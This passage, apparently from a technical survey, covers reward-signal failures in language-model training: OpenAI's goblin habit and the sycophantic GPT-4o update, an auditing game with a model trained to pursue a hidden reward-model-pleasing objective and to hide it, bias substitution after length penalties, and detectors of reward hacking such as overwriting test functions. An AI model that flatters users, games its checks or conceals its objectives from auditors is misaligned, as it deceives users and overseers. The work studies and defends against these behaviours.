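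**Spread to other prompts.** OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without that prompt. As an invented example, mentions might rise from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.08% without it.

The formula for the optimal policy does not predict this. It treats each prompt separately, so if no answer to a prompt earns the bonus, those answers should keep their starting probabilities. But a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned under one can carry over to others. OpenAI concludes that the evidence suggests such a transfer. A second cause acting on all prompts alike would also have produced parallel rises, though, and the tracking alone can't rule one out.

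The habit could also spread through fine-tuning data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples for later models. Once the reward had made goblins more common in the outputs, some outputs that mentioned them became fine-tuning examples, which taught the next model to write about goblins even without the reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

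**Removing the cause.** In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often afterwards, but OpenAI attributes this to retiring the personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt that Codex gives the model. The instruction suppresses the mentions without changing the model's weights.

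GPT-5.5's behaviour fits the diagnosis, but the report contains no figures for a model trained without the reward. Even a drop in goblin mentions in the next model would not show which repair had worked, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time. To separate the two effects, a developer could train four small policies, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and keeping or removing the filtered examples, and count the goblin mentions in each policy's output.

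*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* reports a laboratory version of this test. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained on an LLM judge's scores picked up a preference from the judge. The researchers scored every answer with two judges that had different preferences, such as elephants and tigers, and trained the policy on

r = c + α × s

where c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between them. With α = 1, this is exactly the first judge's score. With α = 0, only the part that the judges share remains. In both settings that the researchers tested, setting α to 0 stopped the preference from passing to the policy, which still learned the required format. The part they removed made up only a few per cent of the variance in the reward. A signal that small would be easy to overlook in a plot of total scores, but it was enough to transmit the preference.

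### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and removed it much faster than it later removed the goblins. It finished the rollout on a Friday and had noticed a problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The investigation was weaker on the other steps. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so it had no count from before the launch to compare with. It did not specifically ask the internal experts who tried the model to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI set the experts' concerns aside because the model had done well in offline tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version.

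The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that the update's new reward signal used. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, this preference raises both the reward in training and the test result. The good result would then partly reflect that training had worked as designed. An independent measure would have had people or an LLM judge look for flattery, whether or not users enjoyed it.

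With several reward signals in play, comparing scores also requires the weight of each signal. For a given behaviour,

total bonus = sum over signals of (weight × score difference)

Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one under the main reward but 1.5 points higher under the user ratings. The table shows the effect of changing only the weights, with β fixed at 0.25.

| Weight of main reward | Weight of user ratings | Total bonus for flattery | Odds of flattery multiplied by |
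|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | +0.25 | 2.7 |

Neither signal has changed, but training discourages flattery in the first row and encourages it in the last. OpenAI gives this kind of explanation, saying that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal. It says user ratings probably amplified the shift, but it published no score comparison to support this. It also reports that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, without evidence that it did so broadly.

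Restoring the old version showed that the update was to blame, but not which part of it, because the rollback removed the new signal, the memory changes and the fresher data together. Testing each change alone had not revealed the fault, so a better experiment is to retrain the full update several times, leaving out a different change each time. The change whose omission reduces sycophancy most is likely to matter most.

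### The auditing game

Nobody knows for certain what caused either habit, so we can't tell from these cases how often such investigations find the right answer. In 2025, a team at Anthropic built a case with a known answer for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of doing whatever it believed reward models liked, then asked other researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

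The researchers began by inventing 52 errors that reward models might make. For instance, reward models supposedly gave any recipe a higher score if it included chocolate, favoured an unidiomatic naming style when scoring Python code, and gave lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers generated documents that described these errors as real, many citing a fictional Oxford study, and continued the model's pretraining on those documents. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the errors, with a simulated reward model that actually had them. They also trained the model to conceal this objective when questioned.

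The other five errors appeared in the documents, but the team never rewarded the model for exploiting them. The model still exploited them more often as the later training went on. It also acted on errors it had just read about. In one test, it received several news articles, including one about reward models' supposed preference for code blocks, and a question about a different article. It sometimes added a pointless code block to its answer, and it was more likely to adopt such a preference when the article attributed it to reward models than to, say, mathematicians. These behaviours were much rarer when the team skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training.

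No reward signal in training had favoured the five extra behaviours, so an auditor who compared scores, as OpenAI did with goblins, would find no cause for them. The organisers of the game made use of this by planning to ask the teams to explain one of the five, a habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself. The training data the teams received contained no rewarded examples of it.

Four teams took part. To succeed, a team had to attribute the poetry habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors.

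| Team | Access | How it discovered the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd answers, then sparse autoencoder features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Odd answers, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Questions through an API only | Did not discover it | More than 70 |

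All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the pretraining sample they received. A researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which internal features were active, and found one that responded to text about reward model errors. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's private reasoning and let the model continue. The team noticed repeated mentions of reward models and an Oxford study among hundreds of continuations. It was about to search the data for those terms when a search for a fictional person's name turned up one of the documents.

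Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could have found the answer by asking about the Oxford study by name, because the model then described the errors in detail, but the team had no reason to ask. It also could not rule out simpler explanations that the data would have excluded, such as direct training on each quirk.

The game is good evidence that access to training data helps, but it is weak evidence of how much each technique helps. The teams differed in size and background, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic. Anthropic had originally planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but the organisers split it in two after a member in New York found the documents before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up. Team 1's time therefore partly reflects luck. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary semantic search could have found the same documents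 as the successful teams' features, if the auditor knew roughly what to look for.

### What later methods recover

Anthropic did not release the original model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a public equivalent from Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct training on pairs of answers, one that exploited many of the errors and one that exploited few. The resulting model also exploited errors that the pairs did not cover. A model fine-tuned on only the high-scoring answers generalised less in this way.

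The replica hides its objective better than the original did. An auditor can try to get past a model's training as an assistant by having it write the user's next message or complete a third-person description of "the assistant". In the original, these techniques revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. In the replica, both rates fell to nearly zero after the concealment training. The researchers did find one sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited various errors, such as quoting a country's population for no reason or recommending films. But the feature also responds to chemistry and to machine learning in general, and no team has audited the replica blind, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's importance.

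**Comparing the model with its base.** In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both the replica and the original Llama model on ordinary web text. At each position they listed the 100 tokens whose scores the extra training had raised most, then ranked tokens by how often they appeared in these lists. The top tokens included "AI", "chocolate", "decimal", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. The researchers connected tokens in the ranking to at least a third of the 52 errors. With Spanish and multilingual text, the ranking included words for colours, which correspond to one of the errors held out of the later training.

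They made these connections with the list of errors in front of them. An auditor without that list who saw "Kotlin" near the top would know that the training had involved Kotlin, but not that the model believed reward models disliked one of Kotlin's features. The method needs few resources and no prior suspicion, so it makes sense as a first step in deciding what to test. However, it requires the base model's scores, which an outside auditor may not have.

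**Training the model to report on itself.** *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) added a small set of extra weights to the replica and trained them to review the model's answers honestly. The auditor switches these weights on only after the model has answered, so they cannot affect the answer. The table shows results on a test set in which half the answers exploited one of the errors.

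| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The replica, without the extra weights | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| The original Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The replica, with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The original Llama (second row) had no information about the fictional study but still flagged nearly half of the exploiting answers, presumably because chocolate in a savoury recipe looks odd to anyone. Dietz and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that an outside reviewer cannot detect these errors because they are fictional. The remaining 50-point gap and the written reviews, which often named the specific error and sometimes the Oxford study, are better evidence that the extra weights draw on what the replica learned. A version trained with no examples related to reward hacking did equally well overall.

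The results are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tried two to four review instructions for each version and reported the best. Precision would also be much lower in ordinary use. If one answer in 100 exploited an error, only about 17% of flagged answers would do so.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked both the replica and the original Llama yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives. The replica answered "no" to 8 of the 11 questions whose truthful answer was "yes". The original model has no hidden objective but claimed to have one, and it made three other false confessions. When asked whether they aimed to do whatever they believed reward models rate highly, the original model said yes and the replica said no, so both answers were wrong. Cooney and colleagues doubt that Llama 3.3 70B can reliably report on its own objectives. If they are right,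 a lie detector that misses the replica's "lies" may not be faulty, because the replica may not believe its answers are false.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* studies the original Haiku model again, using networks that turn a model's internal activations into written descriptions. AI agents given these descriptions did better than agents without them, and could identify the problem even without the training data. The human team without training data had failed, but it also had no access to activations.

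### Planted objectives and natural ones

When researchers plant an objective in a model, auditors can check their findings against it to measure how often a method succeeds and how often it raises false alarms. They cannot do this with a habit that nobody planted, like the goblins. The auditing game also showed that a model can learn to pursue whatever it believes graders like, and then exploit errors that its training never rewarded, but it did not show that models develop this objective on their own, because the team wrote documents to encourage it.

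Those documents probably make planted objectives easier to find. The training data of both the original model and the replica contains text that states what is wrong with the grader, whereas OpenAI's investigators had no such text to search for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours. Some had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. With only a chat interface, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best of the added tools, which generated varied openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0% overall and to more than 80% on the models trained on documents. The gains were modest on the models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared after the stronger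 of two kinds of concealment training.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results on the same 56 models, using extra weights that train a model to describe its own learned behaviours. But a behaviour learned from a reward may be harder to describe than one learned from documents or selected examples, since the model only received scores.

In other respects the planted cases are harder than natural ones. The GPT models had no special training to hide their references to goblins, and anyone could count them in the outputs. A method that fails against a model trained to resist questioning might still work on an ordinary fault.

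The game also contained no real faulty grader to find. The 52 errors were fictional, and the team had built 47 of them into the simulated reward model. Auditors succeeded by discovering what the model had learned about reward models, whereas an auditor tracing a natural habit has to find out what the actual reward signals favoured. That requires the developer to have kept the training outputs with the score each signal gave them. OpenAI still had those records, so it could compare outputs with and without goblins months after the first complaints.

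## Penalising a known bias and checking what replaces it

When an audit finds that a reward model favours an irrelevant feature, such as length, developers usually keep the model and try to remove the bias. The standard method is to estimate how much of the reward depends on that feature and subtract that part. The feature then usually becomes less common in the policy's answers, but the policy may exploit another bias more than before. Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*.

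### Subtracting the bias

Suppose the auditor can measure several features of each answer, such as its length and how confident it sounds. A linear regression on the audit set finds the weights that best predict the reward from these features:

r = g₁ × feature₁ + g₂ × feature₂ + … + remainder

Each weight g is the change in reward that goes with one more unit of a feature when the other features stay the same. To remove a feature's influence, the developer replaces r with

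M(r) = r − g × feature

If g is 0.5 points per 100 words, for example, M(r) takes 0.5 points off an answer for every 100 words it contains.

A developer might then check the repair by rerunning the same regression on the same data. The weight on length will be exactly zero, because subtracting g × length from the reward lowers that weight by g and leaves the others unchanged. The repair therefore always passes this test, even if longer answers really were better and the subtraction removed useful information.

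Published repairs for length bias are more elaborate. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a smooth curve of reward against length, so the length bonus can differ between short and long answers. It then subtracts the curve from the scores without retraining the reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a second model to predict the part of the reward that comes from length. The reward model trains on the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and those predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. Fein and colleagues find a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long from short answers, and remove it.

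The evidence for these repairs often comes from benchmarks. On RewardBench, the calibration in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* raised the accuracy of nearly every reward model tested and never lowered it by more than about one point. This is better evidence than a retest for length bias alone, because the calibration could have reduced accuracy. But the benchmark's answers are fixed, and a policy trained on the repaired reward will write different ones.

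### How another bias takes over

Lamparth and colleagues work out what happens in a simple case where the starting model's features follow a normal distribution. Suppose that length and confidence each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the starting model's answers, with a correlation of ρ between them. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β). Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a weighted sum gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a shifted mean:

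shift in length = (length weight + ρ × confidence weight) / β

shift in confidence = (ρ × length weight + confidence weight) / β

This example uses a correlation of −0.5, a weight of 0.5 on each feature, and β = 1. All shifts are measured from the starting model, in standard deviations.

| | Length weight | Confidence weight | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
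| After the repair | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.50 |

Removing the length bonus makes answers shorter, as intended, but it also doubles the rise in confidence, even though the weight on confidence has not changed. The length bonus had favoured long answers, which tended to sound less confident, so it had partly cancelled the bonus for confidence.

Subtracting these formulas gives the effect of the repair on the average of any feature:

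change = −(covariance with length) × (length weight removed) / β

The result therefore depends on how the features are related in the starting model's answers. If long answers had also sounded more confident, the repair would have reduced both biases. For the appliance company, removing a bonus for apologies could make unauthorised promises of compensation more common if the chatbot tends to offer compensation instead of an apology, and less common if it tends to offer both together.

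Length is also related to other biases in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts describing disputes in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic answers. However, when the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the same posts, the verdict had no reliable link to answer length, so the relationship depends on how the auditor measures sycophancy.

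### The length-penalty experiment

To see whether this happens in training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training reward was

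r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, the policy lost 8 points for every 100 tokens. The team trained four policies at each of three penalty levels, for 600 steps each, then tested them on material outside the training set. TriviaQA contains factual questions that the policy answers in its own words, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions. For TriviaQA, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right.

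| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of chat answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, and its stated confidence became a worse predictor of which answers were right. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so ordinary training on this reward model does not explain the change. Checking only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

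Lamparth and colleagues attribute the shift in confidence to reduced hedging. Expressions of doubt add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and earlier studies found that reward models tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the shift.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for 0.04. The experiment does not establish why a penalty on long chat answers made short factual ones less accurate. More refusals would also lower accuracy, and the team did not count them, though it considers a rise unlikely. The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

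The strength of the penalty also matters. The team chose λ by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as the starting model's, so the penalty had roughly cancelled the growth caused by training. The changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which made answers shorter than before training. The team regards λ = 4 as an intermediate case that four training runs were too few to resolve. Another possibility is that a moderate penalty does little harm.

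The penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, contrary to the pattern that the Reddit answers might suggest. Without the penalty, the policy abandoned 58% of its correct answers when the user questioned them, compared with 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. A correlation between two features is therefore a reason to measure the second after correcting the first, but it does not reliably predict how the second will change.

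The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so the numbers may not apply to larger models. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tested the same form of penalty on three other policies with a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, quality still declined late in training, but the remaining problem was excessive caution and refusals. The paper gives examples of this but does not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy. If the pattern is real, it is almost the opposite of overconfidence, and a developer who tracked only confidence could have missed it.

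### Why a fixed audit set cannot certify a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing the policies trained before and after each repair. They ask whether the true reward changed and whether any *spurious* feature other than the targeted one changed. A feature is spurious if, once the prompt and the other features are known, it carries no further information about the average true reward.

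| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They classify the λ = 8 policies as harmful bias substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy to measure true reward. Another class, *audit-distribution sensitivity*, covers repairs whose outcome changes with the data used to estimate g. For instance, a repair might succeed if the developer estimates the length bias from human labels but overcorrect if the estimate comes from an LLM judge's labels.

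The classes compare averages, so they can miss changes that cancel out. If a repair makes half the answers more confident and the other half equally less confident, the average stays the same and the repair can still count as a successful mitigation. The classes also count a change in either direction, so a repair that also reduces a second bias gets the label "contaminated success" or "bias substitution". A developer should report the direction of each change along with the label.

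The paper's main theorem is that no score calculated on the audit distribution can distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every answer in the audit set. The proof keeps the reward, the repair and the audit set fixed, and changes only the starting model.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose the reward weights length, confidence and accuracy at 0.5 each, the true reward is accuracy alone, and β = 1. The three features are independent in the audit set, but the four starting models differ in how length is related to confidence and accuracy. The formula for the effect of a repair gives the change for each model.

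| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.25 | −0.10 | Harmful bias substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | Overcorrection |

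Every answer in the audit set has the same original score, repaired score and true reward in all four cases. Any benchmark accuracy, correlation or win rate calculated from that set must therefore be the same too, so it cannot reveal which outcome will occur. Knowing the true reward doesn't help, because it only tells the auditor how good the audit answers are, and the outcome depends on which answers the policy will write. (The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between the two spurious features, so the second bias falls in cases B and C. Reversing the sign leaves the argument intact and makes the substitution easier to see.)

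The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common, so benchmark scores can still be informative. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues review, compared ten reward models and found that the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

The proof also relies on the audit answers coming from a different source than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate the outcome without any training. To do this, the developer weights each answer by exp(r/β) before the repair and by exp(M(r)/β) after it, rescales the weights for each prompt, and compares the weighted averages of quality and of each feature. This takes little compute, but it becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, because a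 few high-scoring answers may determine the result and answers missing from the sample have no influence.

Repairs usually change the spread of the rewards, which benchmark scores that depend only on rankings also do not detect. The optimal policy depends on r/β, so a repair that reduces the standard deviation of the rewards from 2.0 to 1.6 has the same effect on training as raising β by 25%. Every bias may then look weaker because the policy has moved less from the reference policy. The spread can also increase if the removed feature had been cancelling others.

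A second theorem shows that the developer can determine the outcome by optimising one policy against the original reward and another against the repaired one, then measuring the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature under each policy. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the classes are themselves comparisons of these averages. In practice, it is hard to measure the true reward and to list every spurious feature.

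### Two published repairs under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the calibration from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and the internal-direction method of Fein and colleagues on five reward models. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, with and without each repair. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The team fitted the repairs on one group of prompts and tested them on another.

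Across the five models, the calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure pools answers to all the prompts, whereas best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt. When the team calculated the correlation within each prompt, they found that the calibration slightly raised its average absolute value, from 0.103 to 0.116.

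For example, suppose that answers to essay questions average 500 words and a score of 5, and answers to factual questions average 50 words and a score of 1. Within each type of question, length has no effect on the score. In the pooled data, however, the score rises by 4 points over 450 words, or about 0.9 points per 100 words. Subtracting this trend removes the pooled correlation, but it also penalises longer answers to the same question, where there was no length bias.

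The table shows the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval and how often a judge preferred the answers selected after the repair to those selected before it. This win rate is corrected for length, and 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
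| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all three Skywork models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. Quality improved slightly for two reward models, fell slightly for two and did not change measurably for the fifth. On the mathematics problems, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 picked a correct answer fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, and the other models' rates changed by 0.6 percentage points or less.

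Removing the internal direction worked better. It moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five models and raised the win rate for four, but it lowered the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 to 46.2%, the worst result in the table. Before the repair, that model had given shorter answers slightly higher scores, so it had no bias towards long answers to remove. On mathematics, the repair raised the oldest model's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and hardly affected the others.

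The comparison has a few weaknesses. Lamparth and Fein helped to develop the method that did better. That method also learns from long and short answers to the same prompt, and best-of-n likewise selects among answers to the same prompt. The team ran the calibration method at one fixed strength, although that method's developers had found a stronger setting best on RewardBench. Most of the differences in win rate are small, and the length correction may not fully separate quality from length. The re-test tracked no features other than length, so where quality fell, the results cannot be used to distinguish overcorrection from bias substitution.

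Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to certify that a repair had succeeded. In five, including the two they re-tested, true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported that the trained or selected answers improved, but did not track a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure how quality changed after optimisation. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers. Many of the repairs may still work well, since 25 of the works did not report enough evidence to tell.

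*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also shows why it matters which answers a reward is tested on. It added a length penalty to a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy's outputs became shorter. But in 11 of 12 penalised settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the reward implied by the policy, measured on the policy's own answers.

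### A checklist for testing a repair

The recommendations from Lamparth and colleagues lead to the following procedure:

1. **Estimate the bias within prompts.** Subtract each prompt's average from the rewards and the features before running the regression. This prevents differences between essay and factual questions from being mistaken for a length bias. Repeat the estimate with labels from a different source, such as people instead of an LLM judge.
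2. **Optimise against both rewards.** Use the original and the repaired reward in best-of-n trials or, if the repair is meant for training, in short reinforcement learning runs, with the same prompts and settings.
3. **Measure quality independently.** The judge should not share the reward model's instructions or training data.
4. **Track features that the repair did not target.** Include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and add any biases that an automated search found in this reward model. Look at the spread of each feature as well as its average.
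5. **Use at least two starting models from different families.** Report each result separately, because an average could hide a repair that helps one model and harms the other.
6. **Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the repair.** If it changes, rescale the repaired reward to the original spread and repeat the run, to separate the effect of removing the bias from that of weaker or stronger optimisation.
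7. **If quality does not improve, try weaker repairs.** Replace g with c × g for several values of c between 0 and 1. If some partial repair beats the original reward, the full one was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

The last step matters especially for length, because a longer answer is sometimes more complete. In one of the surveyed works, two methods for reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

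The fourth step produces false alarms if the list is long. Lamparth and colleagues do not correct for this, because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a substitution. A developer can check any apparent change with new prompts and training runs.

Suppose the appliance company subtracts 0.4 points, the bias its auditor measured, from the reward for every answer that contains an apology. It then trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, and collects 1,000 answers from each. Apologies fall from 50% to 20% of answers, and experts accept 70% of answers before the repair and 71% after it, a difference well within sampling error. But unauthorised promises of compensation rise from 3% to 8%, which is about five standard errors. If the company had tracked only apologies and overall acceptance, it would probably have approved the repair. It could reasonably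 correct the reward for promises too, but it would then have to repeat the whole test, because the second correction could make some other behaviour more common. Even if the repeated test found no problems, that result would apply only to the features on the company's list.

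## Adding a detector to the reward and checking for evasion

A script can count words or apologies, but many failures have no feature that easy to measure. A coding model may write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. A support chatbot may tell a customer that it has passed on a report of danger when it has not. For such failures, developers can train a *detector*, a classifier specialised for one kind of failure, and use its output to change the reward. Some detectors read the text of an answer, and others are probes that read a model's activations. Every detector is also a learned grader that misses some failures, and once it is part of the reward, training favours the failures it misses.

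### Penalties, screening and gating

A *detector penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every flagged answer. *Screening* drops flagged answers from the training batch. *Gating* multiplies the reward by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the detector's confidence that something is wrong rises.

In GRPO, an answer's *advantage* is the difference between its reward and its group's average. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a policy writes four programs for one problem: a hack that the detector flags, a correct solution and two failed attempts. The hack and the correct solution each earn 1, and the failures earn 0. These are the advantages:

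| | Flagged hack | Correct solution | Each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Penalty of 1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Screening | (dropped) | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Gating with a factor of 0.1 | −0.18 | +0.73 | −0.28 |

A penalty of 1 gives the hack the same reward as a failed attempt, and a penalty of 2 gives it a much lower one. Screening removes the hack's reward but does not directly discourage it.

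Gating looks similar to a penalty of 1 in this group, but it can fail completely in others. If the other three programs had all failed, the hack would still have the highest reward, 0.1 against 0. GRPO usually divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (the table leaves this step out), which would give the hack exactly the same advantage as without gating. Gating also requires positive rewards, because multiplying a flagged answer's score of −2 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2.

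### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average and a hack earns 1. The detector flags 90% of hacks and 5% of honest answers. With a penalty of λ, the average rewards are

honest: 0.4 − 0.05 × λ
hack: 1 − 0.90 × λ

With λ = 1, honesty wins by 0.35 to 0.10. The smallest penalty that makes honesty pay is the hack's lead in reward divided by the difference between the two flag rates:

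(1 − 0.4) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.71

If the detector flags a hack only 30% of the time, that hack scores 0.70 at λ = 1 and scores higher than honest work until λ exceeds 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4. If the detector flags the hack no more often than honest work, no value of λ makes honest work score higher.

These averages hide two issues. An average of 0.4 for honest attempts may combine easy problems that the policy nearly always solves with hard ones that it never solves. On a hard problem with λ = 1, an honest attempt earns −0.05 and the hack earns 0.10, so hacking still earns more. To reverse this, λ would have to exceed 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18.

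The 90% is an average too. Suppose 99% of hacks are of a common kind that the detector flags 90% of the time, and 1% are of a rare kind that it flags 30% of the time. Its overall recall is 89.4%. At λ = 1, the rare kind earns 0.60 more reward on average than the common kind. If each hack earns the average reward for its kind and β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy gives a rough estimate that training multiplies the odds of the rare kind relative to the common kind by e^6, or about 400. The rare kind then makes up about 80% of hacks, and recall falls to about 42% with no change to the detector.

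A very large penalty is risky because it also applies to the 5% of honest answers that the detector flags by mistake. With λ = 5, a correct solution that is wrongly flagged earns −4, which is less than the 0 earned by a failed attempt that isn't flagged. Training would then discourage whatever feature triggered the flag, even if good solutions need it.

### Penalty against screening

An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compares penalties and screening. Researchers trained the model with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems, in an environment where a submitted program could replace the function meant to check it. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps without a detector, it hacked about 79% of the test problems.

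The researchers then added detectors to the reward and trained three policies for each combination of detector and method. They set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct program.

- **Ground truth.** A full set of hidden tests showed exactly which programs were hacks. With a penalty, hacking stayed at about 0%. With screening, it rose to 0.9%.
- **Probe.** With a penalty, no run learned to hack. With screening, one of the three did.
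- **LLM judge.** With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the detector, the penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs learned to hack.

Screening did not keep hacking at zero, even with a perfect detector. Some programs replaced the checking function but were also correct, so they did not count as hacks and kept their reward. Replacing the function became more common during training, and a few real hacks appeared as it did.

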